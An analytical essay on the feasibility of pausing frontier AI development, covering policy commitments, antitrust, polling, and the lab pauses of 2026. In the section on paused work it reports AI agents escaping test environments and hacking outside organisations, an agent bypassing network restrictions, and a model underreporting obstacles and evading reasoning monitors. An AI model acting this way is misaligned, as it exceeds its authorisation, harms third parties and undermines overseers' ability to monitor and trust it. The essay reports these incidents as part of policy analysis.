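In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to stop developing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind what the models could do. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy replaces the old promise with published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

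Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic developed this argument in a June essay, which *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) summarises. Anthropic argued that if one company stopped, another would take the lead, and the world would still have no process for deciding when AI had become too dangerous to build. A slowdown could also leave everyone less safe if it let the least careful developers catch up.

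This is a reasonable argument, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. Since then, its models had become more capable, which made the promise more likely to require an actual pause, and its revenue had grown, so a pause would cost more. The case fits the claim that stopping becomes harder with time. But one decision can't show how much of the change was due to money, because a company with no revenue might also have decided that its rivals made the promise pointless.

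The new condition is weakest in a close race, when companies need it most because they are more likely to cut corners. A company with a comfortable lead has room to stop, but in a close race every competitor has an excuse to continue. thezvi finds the same position in Anthropic's listing documents. On his reading, the company will not slow down alone, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI.

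Even so, a company can pause without having promised to. On the day of the listing, Amodei said Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident its models were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he added, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Eleven days later he announced the training delay that coincided with a jump in the share price.

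### Why companies can't simply agree to stop

Companies that won't stop alone could agree to stop together, but such an agreement might be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause as an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop and release new products.

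The antitrust risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a safety test pauses work on it, and the others pause work on similar models. If each company makes its own decision under public pressure, there is no agreement to prosecute. A formal contract between the companies carries the most legal risk. Felstead considers it more defensible for each company to sign separately with the same auditor, but one company's failed test would still stop another's work, which a court might treat as a joint restriction. A pause is more likely to hold if the companies commit in writing, notify each other and punish cheating, but each of these steps also helps to prove that an illegal agreement exists.

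Safety may not be an adequate defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, calling it an attack on the law's basic policy. A court might treat catastrophic risks from AI differently, but a company would have to spend years in litigation to find out. Customers who won could claim three times their losses, so the potential damages grow as customers spend more on AI.

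Congress could remove most of the antitrust risk by requiring developers to stop at a given level of capability, since complying with a law does not count as conspiring with competitors. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but thinks it unlikely in the near term. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are reviewing their guidance on cooperation between competitors and could say which safety agreements they would tolerate. OpenAI has lobbied for antitrust protection for sharing information, but that protection would not by itself cover an agreement to stop.

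### Companies that ask for a slower pace

Leading AI companies kept discussing restraint in 2026 even as their wealth grew. In June, Anthropic called for a way to pause development worldwide. In September, Amodei argued in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry might need to slow down. According to Axios, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, which OpenAI helped write, asking Washington to support an international system for slowing development.

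Some companies have also supported state regulation. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans. But a company can publish its plans and keep training, so its support for such a law is weak evidence of how it would respond to a halt.

Critics suspect the companies' calls for a slower pace are self-serving. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), an article republished from The Conversation, lists several ways the leading companies could benefit from a pause. It could head off stricter legislation, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could stop smaller and Chinese competitors from catching up. The leading companies could also spend the time earning money from their existing models, and cite safety concerns as the reason for the slowdown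 if progress was slowing anyway. A columnist in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) thinks the rules proposed by the big AI companies amount to self-regulation.

It is reasonable to suspect that leading AI companies support a pause to protect their lead, but that doesn't settle whether a pause is a good idea. A rule can benefit a company and still protect the public from a real danger. The suspicion also fits some of the facts badly. A company that wanted only to protect its lead would have little reason to fund candidates who favour stricter rules for itself, as Anthropic has. Employees with valuable shares would have little reason to sign petitions that could lower the share price. And a pause that stopped only the leaders would give their competitors time to catch up.

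If the critics are right, company influence could sometimes make a halt more likely. The economist Bruce Yandle observed that moral campaigners and businesses that stand to profit often support the same regulation. He called them Baptists and bootleggers, after two groups that favoured laws closing legal bars on Sundays. Leading AI companies might join safety campaigners in supporting a short pause if it also bound their competitors and let them keep selling existing models. They would have much less reason to support a pause lasting years, because they would still have to pay for computing power they were not using.

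## Why visible danger can make a late halt easier

So far, people who want to stop AI have mostly had to rely on arguments when asking others to accept losses. The rival view is that they will later have evidence, because more capable models will cause harms that investigators can examine and courts can award damages for. People who dismissed the danger as science fiction would then find it harder to keep doing so.

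Job losses might create more support for a halt than any argument about safety. On Olson's reasoning, a household that would gain $200 from a bill has little reason to fight for it, but a worker who expects to lose a $50,000 salary has 250 times as much at stake every year and may already belong to a union. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, heard young union members in Michigan worry about the careers they were just starting. Some feared they would spend years training and go into debt for work that AI would then do.

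A halt would only partly serve these workers' interests, though. Someone who has already lost a job to an existing model won't get it back if companies stop training new ones, and might prefer compensation or a ban on using the model. The people with the most to gain from a halt are those whose jobs today's AI can't do but next year's might, and their number shrinks each time the models improve.

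### Shulman's case for waiting

Carl Shulman, who studies how advanced AI could change economies and governments, made the best-known argument for a late pause in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. He did not sign the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, but he agreed with a later statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Shulman argues that a pause does the most good when AI is advancing fastest. He expects progress to speed up enormously once AI can automate AI research, which is also when it might become able to seize power or undermine nuclear deterrence. Suppose the most dangerous stretch of development would take 24 months at today's pace but only two months once AI does the research. A six-month pause would add a quarter to the time for safety work at today's pace and quadruple it at the faster pace. Shulman also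 expects much more political support by then, because AI's abilities would be plain to everyone.

Shulman thinks an early pause could make the later one harder. Companies or countries that stopped alone would lose part of their lead, especially if their rivals kept building chip factories and data centres, and would then find it harder to slow down when it mattered. He would prefer an international deal that controls the pace of AI development when it is fastest. Failing that, he would like the leader to be far enough ahead to spend six or 12 months on safety instead of two.

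Most of this counts against pauses that are voluntary or limited to one country. Shulman says he might think differently about a binding agreement that all the great powers supported. But he would still put an early pause low among his requests to politicians, because it would anger opponents a great deal for an uncertain gain in safety. He would rather ask for work on making AI reliable and for government powers to supervise developers.

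Katja Grace, by contrast, expects a first pause to make people more willing to pause again. Some campaigners who agree with her cite the tendency of American presidents to gain influence when they win votes in Congress, but this is weak evidence because popular presidents win more votes to begin with. A better reply to Shulman is that an early pause is very unlikely without a large rise in public concern. If so, campaigning now helps prepare for the later pause he has in mind without using up support for it.

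Speed is a bigger problem for Shulman's argument. If the dangerous stretch lasts two months, governments have two months to notice it, agree on a response and enforce it. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, Congress took about 17 months to pass an oil spill law, even though it had been debating one for more than a decade. The acceleration that makes a late pause so valuable also leaves governments very little time to order one, unless they have made most of the decisions beforehand.

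### Deciding now to stop later

In a conditional pause, a government decides beforehand the level of capability at which developers must stop. They may resume only after showing that they can control the danger. One proposal from 2023 based this level on a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep itself running. Developers would stop once a model could do 80 per cent of the necessary steps with 80 per cent reliability.

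Nobody has to give up anything they already do under such a rule, so customers and investors have little immediate reason to fight it. It should also appeal to people who would reject a ban today but agree that nobody should build a very dangerous system. Safety researchers could keep studying better models in the meantime. If public concern grows as expected, the pause would begin when people were more willing to accept it, and might last longer.

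Under a conditional pause, a company has to shelve a nearly finished product when the model reaches the threshold. Anthropic pledged such a pause but abandoned the pledge in less than three years. A law would be harder to drop, because 41 senators could block its repeal. A president could still decline to enforce it, and companies could dispute the test results or train their models to do badly on the tests. Lawmakers could guard against that by setting the threshold low, but then the pause would come sooner and companies would fight harder to stop the law from passing.

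### From attention to law

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how what he called focusing events change what governments work on. These are rare, sudden events that do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. Defenders of existing policy therefore have no head start in explaining what happened, which gives their critics a chance to be heard.

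Birkland found that the results depended heavily on who was ready to use that opportunity. American scientists and engineers had long pressed for better protection against earthquakes, so they had proposals to offer after each one. No comparable group pressed for protection against hurricanes, and Congress responded to hurricanes mainly with relief money.

According to John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a government is likely to act when officials recognise a problem, somebody has a workable proposal, and the political mood is favourable. Kingdon called such a moment a policy window. It usually closes quickly, so successful advocates prepare their proposals years ahead and wait for a problem to attach them to. Anyone who hopes for a late halt therefore has a reason to draft the law and design the inspection system early.

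Public attention also fades. In a 1972 article about environmental politics, the economist Anthony Downs described a cycle in which the public discovers a problem with alarm and expects a quick solution. People then learn how much the solution would cost and who would have to pay, and many lose interest or turn to something newer. Dependence on AI would make this realization more discouraging, since voters frightened by an incident would soon hear what a halt could do to their pensions. A government that ordered a halt at the height of the alarm would have to maintain it after the danger had left the news, while the losses continued.

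Downs thought only some problems went through this cycle, mainly those that hurt a minority, because most people could forget about them. If AI put a large share of the workforce out of work, many people would be reminded of it every day. Downs also expected pollution to hold attention longer than most issues, partly because people could blame a few rich companies for it, and AI companies fit that description well. Even after interest fades, the agencies and laws created during the alarm usually remain, so a conditional pause that became law during a few months of public anger could take effect years later.

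Local votes on data centres show how quickly public attention can lead to a law when people can decide directly. In June 2026, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres by 86 per cent to 14, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026). The ban stopped at least one project that was almost ready for construction, even though its developers had already spent money on planning.

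Texas Governor Greg Abbott had wanted his state to be the centre of AI development, but as opposition grew he announced that it would stop issuing permits for new data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the state shut down its automatic permit system only after a campaign group found that some permits were still going out. Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the pause was "in name only", promised a real moratorium and beat him in November. A national halt might also start with an announcement that satisfies the public for a time while most of the work continues. Americans can't vote directly on a national halt, so they would depend on Congress or the president to act.

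### The dispute over warning shots

Writers on AI risk often call a focusing event a warning shot. Many hope that a limited disaster will create the political will that arguments have not. Some campaigners for a pause call this a fantasy, and one imagines a case in which an AI that runs intensive-care equipment decides that its patients would be better off dead and kills several thousand of them. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators identify the AI as the cause, many people have settled on another explanation or stopped following the story, and the next incident shocks them less.

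A near miss is easy to dismiss because it does little damage. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users. It had no way to carry out the threats, so many people found them funny, and Microsoft adjusted the software. Observers disagreed about whether the episode showed that the company couldn't control its own product or was a bug that engineers had fixed.

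The second group may sometimes be right. After air crashes, manufacturers fix the faults that investigators find, and nobody concludes that all aircraft should be grounded. If AI failures are similar, they are a reason for repairs and better testing. But if new failures keep appearing after each repair, it becomes harder to believe that every fault is isolated. Several modest incidents might therefore persuade people whom a single one would not. The incidents of 2026 did lead companies to pause some of their work.

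An incident can also make a government speed up. Officials who blame terrorists or China may decide that their country needs better AI to defend itself. A government that fears the AI itself has a reason to stop, but one that thinks AI is enormously powerful and controllable has a strong reason to race. Moderate alarm could therefore be worse than indifference. The response depends heavily on who or what caused the incident. If an American model disobeys its own developer, Washington has no foreign enemy to blame. Fear of a rival can also support restraint. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, partly because each expected the other to answer new defences with more missiles.

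The hardest objection to answer is that the first unmistakable incident may come too late. An AI capable of deceiving its developers might behave well until it could succeed, and nobody can recall a dangerous model once copies have spread. Weaker systems will probably try harmful things first and fail in ways that people notice, but we can't count on that. A conditional pause depends less on luck because test results can trigger it before anyone is hurt. But an AI that could hide its intentions might also hide its abilities from testers.

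### Has public concern risen?

Three American polls from September and October 2026 found widespread unease about AI. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's polling organisation, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. Sixty-four per cent said AI was developing too fast in the United States, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Democrats were more worried than Republicans, but 54 per cent of Republicans also chose "too fast".

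In a CBS News/YouGov poll that September, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 57 per cent of respondents said AI was bad for society, 42 per cent said it was good, and about two-thirds opposed building new data centres in the country, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A third saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, compared with 65 per cent who saw a high risk of many lost jobs and 73 per cent who saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers.

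Each of these figures comes from a single poll, and only repeated questions can show whether concern is growing. Quinnipiac University's polling institute and the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center have each asked some of the same questions twice. The Quinnipiac figures come from *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026), and the Annenberg figures come from *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply, Annenberg survey finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026).

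| Answer | Earlier poll | Later poll |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
| AI will reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac) | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| I oppose new data centres in my area (Annenberg) | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |
| AI's effect on the country over ten years will be negative (Annenberg) | About the same | 39% (June–July 2026) |
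| The government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | About the same | 68% (June–July 2026) |

Quinnipiac's later poll covered 1,397 adults and Annenberg's 1,320. Concern about jobs and daily life clearly rose in the year to March 2026. Over the next few months, opposition to local data centres jumped, but opinions of AI in general hardly moved. Similarly, CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) found in May that a majority of 2,064 adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, as majorities had over the previous year. Annenberg finished its interviews on 19 July, so its results show little about how people reacted to that month's break-in at Hugging Face. On the rival view, concern should rise after such events, but these repeated questions were asked too early to test that.

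Annenberg's results also suggest how dependence might weaken concern. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54 per cent expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 29 per cent of the heaviest users. If using AI makes people less worried about it, its spread could reduce support for a halt even while the danger grows. But people who already like AI are more likely to use it, which could explain the whole difference. Heavy users opposed local data centres about as much as everyone else.

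### What voters put first

How much AI seems to have mattered in the November midterms depends on the question voters were asked. When the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked people what had driven their vote, 1 per cent chose AI, the lowest share for any answer. Yet in NBC's exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. In CBS's exit polls, data centres were also a major factor for more than half of voters (De Pinto, 2026, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*).

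Voters can call many issues major but can name only one as the most important, which helps explain the gap. About nine in ten called the cost of living a major issue, and as many said the same of government corruption. CBS News (2026) reports that when voters had to pick a single issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. Data centres are also easier to have an opinion on than AI policy.

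A low ranking makes politicians less likely to risk much for a halt, and it gives lobbyists more influence, since few voters will check what happened to a bill. A halt is still possible, because restricting an unpopular industry can be fairly safe for a politician when most voters approve and few strongly object. Cygnal also asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, and respondents put AI companies and data centres in the same group as health insurers and drug companies.

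But much of the hostility to data centres has little to do with frontier AI. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which opponents explained their views in their own words. Twenty-eight per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent their utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or its industry. A developer could answer many of the other complaints by building somewhere remote with its own power supply. The law professor Nathaniel Persily thinks wider anxiety about AI also affects how people see the buildings. If he is right, the 13 per cent figure understates how much AI contributes to the opposition.

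People may also dislike AI's effect on society but still want to keep using it themselves. In the ABC poll, 50 per cent said AI was good for them personally, even though a majority called it bad for society. None of the headline questions mentioned a particular halt or its drawbacks. Someone who wants AI to develop more slowly might mean a safety test before each release, or a pause of several years.

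About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). A president who justified a halt as a way to keep AI under control would appeal to a priority that most Democrats and Republicans share.

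Some voters also see little need for further progress. Brent Buchanan, who runs Cygnal, recalled telling focus groups that data centres support services such as satellite navigation and Netflix. According to Mills, some participants answered that those services already worked well enough, and asked, "Why do we need more data centers?" People who think this way might accept a halt to training if they could keep the AI they already use.

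## What was actually paused in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all stopped or postponed some of their work in 2026, a year in which AI companies earned and spent more than ever, so money did not make these pauses impossible. If visible danger makes stopping easier, the pauses should have come soon after something went wrong.

### Agents that reached outside systems

When OpenAI's agents escaped from their hacking test in July, they broke into Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

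Other companies soon reported similar cases, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several of them. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta said in August that its Muse model had reached the internet from a badly configured test and hacked another company. In September Google admitted that Gemini had got into three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

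On 20 September, OpenAI was training an agent to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) describes how, when the agent's searches returned nothing useful, it found a gap in the network restrictions and put questions to a public chatbot. The agent did this even though the training penalised it. This incident is harder to blame on the people who set up the task than the behaviour of the other agents, most of which were taking part in hacking tests.

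By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### The pauses one by one

Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. RL follows pretraining, the long initial stage in which the model learns from a huge body of data.

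| Who and when | What stopped | What continued | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | RL training of its latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs; customer products | Two weeks | Better isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned RL run | The same | Until 28 August | Tests on smaller runs |
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Work on its Astra model that fell short of new security rules | Work that met them | Varied by project | Moving the work to secured systems |
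| Anthropic, disclosed 31 August | External cyber evaluations; higher-risk RL training | Other training | Several weeks | – |
| Meta, disclosed by 15 September | Launch of a Muse model | – | – | – |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training, evaluation and internal tool use of its most capable models | Public services | 11 days | Security tests and repairs |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Release of GPT-6.1 Sol, a sister model | Permanent | A successor came out on 17 November |
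| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks | Decision due in January |

(A dash means unknown.)

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI first stopped internal runs of its frontier models that could execute code or reach the internet. It then checked each job before restarting it, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It kept smaller training runs going partly because it needed them to test whether its new safeguards worked. A law banning all training would prevent such tests unless it exempted them.

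OpenAI slowed Astra for a different reason. On 7 August, it announced that the model might reach "Critical", the company's highest rating for hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a leading company had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI added safeguards, limited access to the model's full hacking abilities, and began releasing it on 3 September, after a delay of a few weeks at most.

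The September pause was the broadest of the year, and it has ended. OpenAI had said it would resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and testing its defences by attacking them. It set teams of agents to break out of its research systems, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* confirms that, after repairs, it restarted RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. The 11 days count from the day of the incident, when OpenAI stopped only the affected run. It decided to pause everything else afterwards, so the wider pause may have been shorter. OpenAI also said it would never resume training the model that had got out.

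OpenAI did not need anyone else's agreement to restart, and it did not announce the restart until 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported that in a review earlier in the year they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards. The Straits Times reports that the two groups had not verified the repairs.

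OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. Seven weeks later the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It isn't clear that the wait produced a safer model than GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. OpenAI's own safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the two models did about equally well on most tests of whether they behave as intended. But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitoring of its reasoning. OpenAI also rated it "High" for the ability to improve AI, the first model the company has released with that rating.

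Meta's delay is the hardest to assess. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

Anthropic paused training twice. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the first pause followed the company's July disclosures and affected unreleased models. The second is a pretraining delay that Amodei announced on 30 November, which no incident prompted. The company wants to protect the model better against theft and be more confident that it will behave as intended, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and is moving more than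 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A METR review described in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) provides some support for this. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, six weeks brings about as much progress as 12 weeks did in 2025. Anthropic will lose less than that, since its smaller-scale research continues.

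Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later ones, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and attributes the difference to investors who want new models quickly. That is plausible, and competition from companies that have promised no waiting period would be enough on its own to explain it.

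### What the pauses cost

The clearest setbacks were in research. OpenAI wrote that its new security rules had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that its new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors, though this varies widely between jobs. The monitoring continues to use that computing power after training resumes.

The pauses did not visibly reduce revenue. OpenAI's revenue reached a record in the third quarter of 2026, which covers the August pauses and most of the September one, and Anthropic's was higher still. Customers kept the models they were already using. Some had to wait seven weeks longer for a better version of Astra, but if Hua's results for programmers apply more widely, many would hardly have noticed.

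Investors did not seem alarmed by the pauses. On 29 September, while OpenAI's training was still paused and a day after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4tn, up from $852bn in March. By mid-November the figure was 11 per cent lower, but a heavy fall in AI shares in the meantime could easily account for that. Anthropic's record listing came less than three months after it disclosed its first pause. Its shares dipped below their offer price in late November, before the second pause was public, and were well above it on the day Amodei announced that pause.

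Longer pauses may not be as cheap. A company earns nothing from a new model until it is released, so a delay in training reduces revenue months later. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $1bn a month for six months, until a competitor matched it. A six-week delay would lose $1.5bn of that $6bn, and a six-month delay would lose all of it. Any such loss from Anthropic's current delay would appear in 2027, so we cannot judge its size from the company's results for autumn 2026.

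UNN also reports that Anthropic recently suspended the public release of new frontier models. If that lasts, it will be a better test than any of the training pauses, because Anthropic would be holding back models it could already be selling.

### Repairs or restraint

These cases are strong evidence against the view that companies this rich can no longer stop anything. Most of the pauses also followed alarming incidents or test results, as the rival view predicts. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it paused that summer anyway, when its revenue was far higher than it had been in February.

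A developer whose agents break into other companies has ordinary commercial reasons to stop and fix the problem. It could face lawsuits, and an agent that can get out of a research system might also expose the company's secrets. A carmaker that stops a production line to repair a fault hasn't shown that it would be willing to stop making cars. OpenAI's August and September pauses look mostly like repairs of this kind, since the company stopped the work it considered unsafe and restarted once it was satisfied with the fixes.

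Anthropic's second delay is better evidence of restraint, since the company had no incident to repair and could lose ground to competitors. Even so, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei does not explain how he would find that out in time. thezvi also wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if it included every developer, since such a pause would remove the fear of authoritarian states getting ahead.

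Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which suggests a limit to how long they could pause alone. If they all stopped for six weeks while Chinese developers kept working at full speed, they would lose between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

Companies can also deliver less than they voluntarily promise. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. According to thezvi, the evaluators have received useful access but less than promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

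### What governments did

No government ordered any of these pauses. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay Astra. The US government did force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for 18 days in June, but that order restricted who could use a finished model and did not stop the company from training the next one.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls on companies to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. A company could meet all of its terms without slowing the training of new models.

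Other measures targeted the construction of data centres. Texas's pause on approvals for new data centres does not affect what companies train in existing ones. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill for a national moratorium on building data centres. Congress has not passed it, and it will lapse when the current session ends on 3 January 2027. They could reintroduce it once Democrats control both chambers, but 41 senators could still block it, and Trump could veto it.

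Amodei's proposed federal law is closer to a halt in one respect, because it would block the training or release of models that reach set levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

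## Stopping training while keeping existing AI services running

A training-only pause would stop companies from training more capable models but let them keep running the ones they already sell. An insurer that relies on AI to process claims could carry on as before. But investors who expected AI to keep improving would still lose money, and rival states would still want proof that the other side had stopped. Such a pause is much easier to enforce while the existing models are safe to leave running.

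### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for this purpose. The treaty aims to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country.

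The draft limits training runs by the number of calculations they use, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP):

| Size of the run (FLOP) | Training a new model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Allowed without approval | Allowed without approval |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Inspectors must approve | Inspectors must approve |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Inspectors must approve | Banned |
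| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | Banned |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. This is above the limit, so companies could not train it again. Between 50 and 100 models were above the limit by mid-2025, and their owners could keep running them. A technical body could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

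Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can tell before training a model what it will be able to do, and because training methods keep improving. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI.

Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a registered data centre within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴.

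Inspectors would then have to tell whether the registered chips were running a model or training one. Chips exchange much more data during training, so connecting them with slow cables would let them serve customers but not train a large model. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the work a data centre had declared. If they still couldn't be sure, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and customers could lose a service that nobody had banned. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that reliable remote monitoring would take another two to five years to develop, and until then inspectors would need regular access to the machines.

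### Whose losses a training-only pause avoids

Daily users and firms would lose very little at first. They might even have less disruption than usual, because AI companies with no new models to sell would have less reason to retire old ones and break the programs that depend on them.

Military analysts could also keep their current tools. The draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, but it accepts that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres. They would still have to show that they were not training anything.

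Chipmakers would do much worse. The United States and China could limit AI chip production to what was needed for replacements and modest expansion, and the draft restricts work on more powerful designs. This would soften the loss for data-centre owners, whose chips would stay competitive for longer. Scher and colleagues note that the American government could take over private chips if it compensated their owners, which would shift part of the loss to taxpayers.

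A country that stopped training would also still fear its rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They propose that both countries stop and inspect each other, but they list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks.

### Where the computing power goes

A ban on training would affect most of the computing power that Anthropic and OpenAI pay for. The AI research group Epoch AI has compiled figures for 2024 and 2025 from press reports. The most recent figures come from Anthropic's prospectus, which Tom's Hardware analysed in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

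| Company and period | Training and research | Serving customers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $4bn | $1.8bn | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9bn | $2.4bn | Tom's Hardware |

The 2026 figure for training and research includes Anthropic's own use of Claude. Anthropic spent up to another $0.6bn on free access for the public. Its revenue grew rapidly, but the share of its computing costs that went to serving paying customers fell from 44 per cent to 27 per cent in a year.

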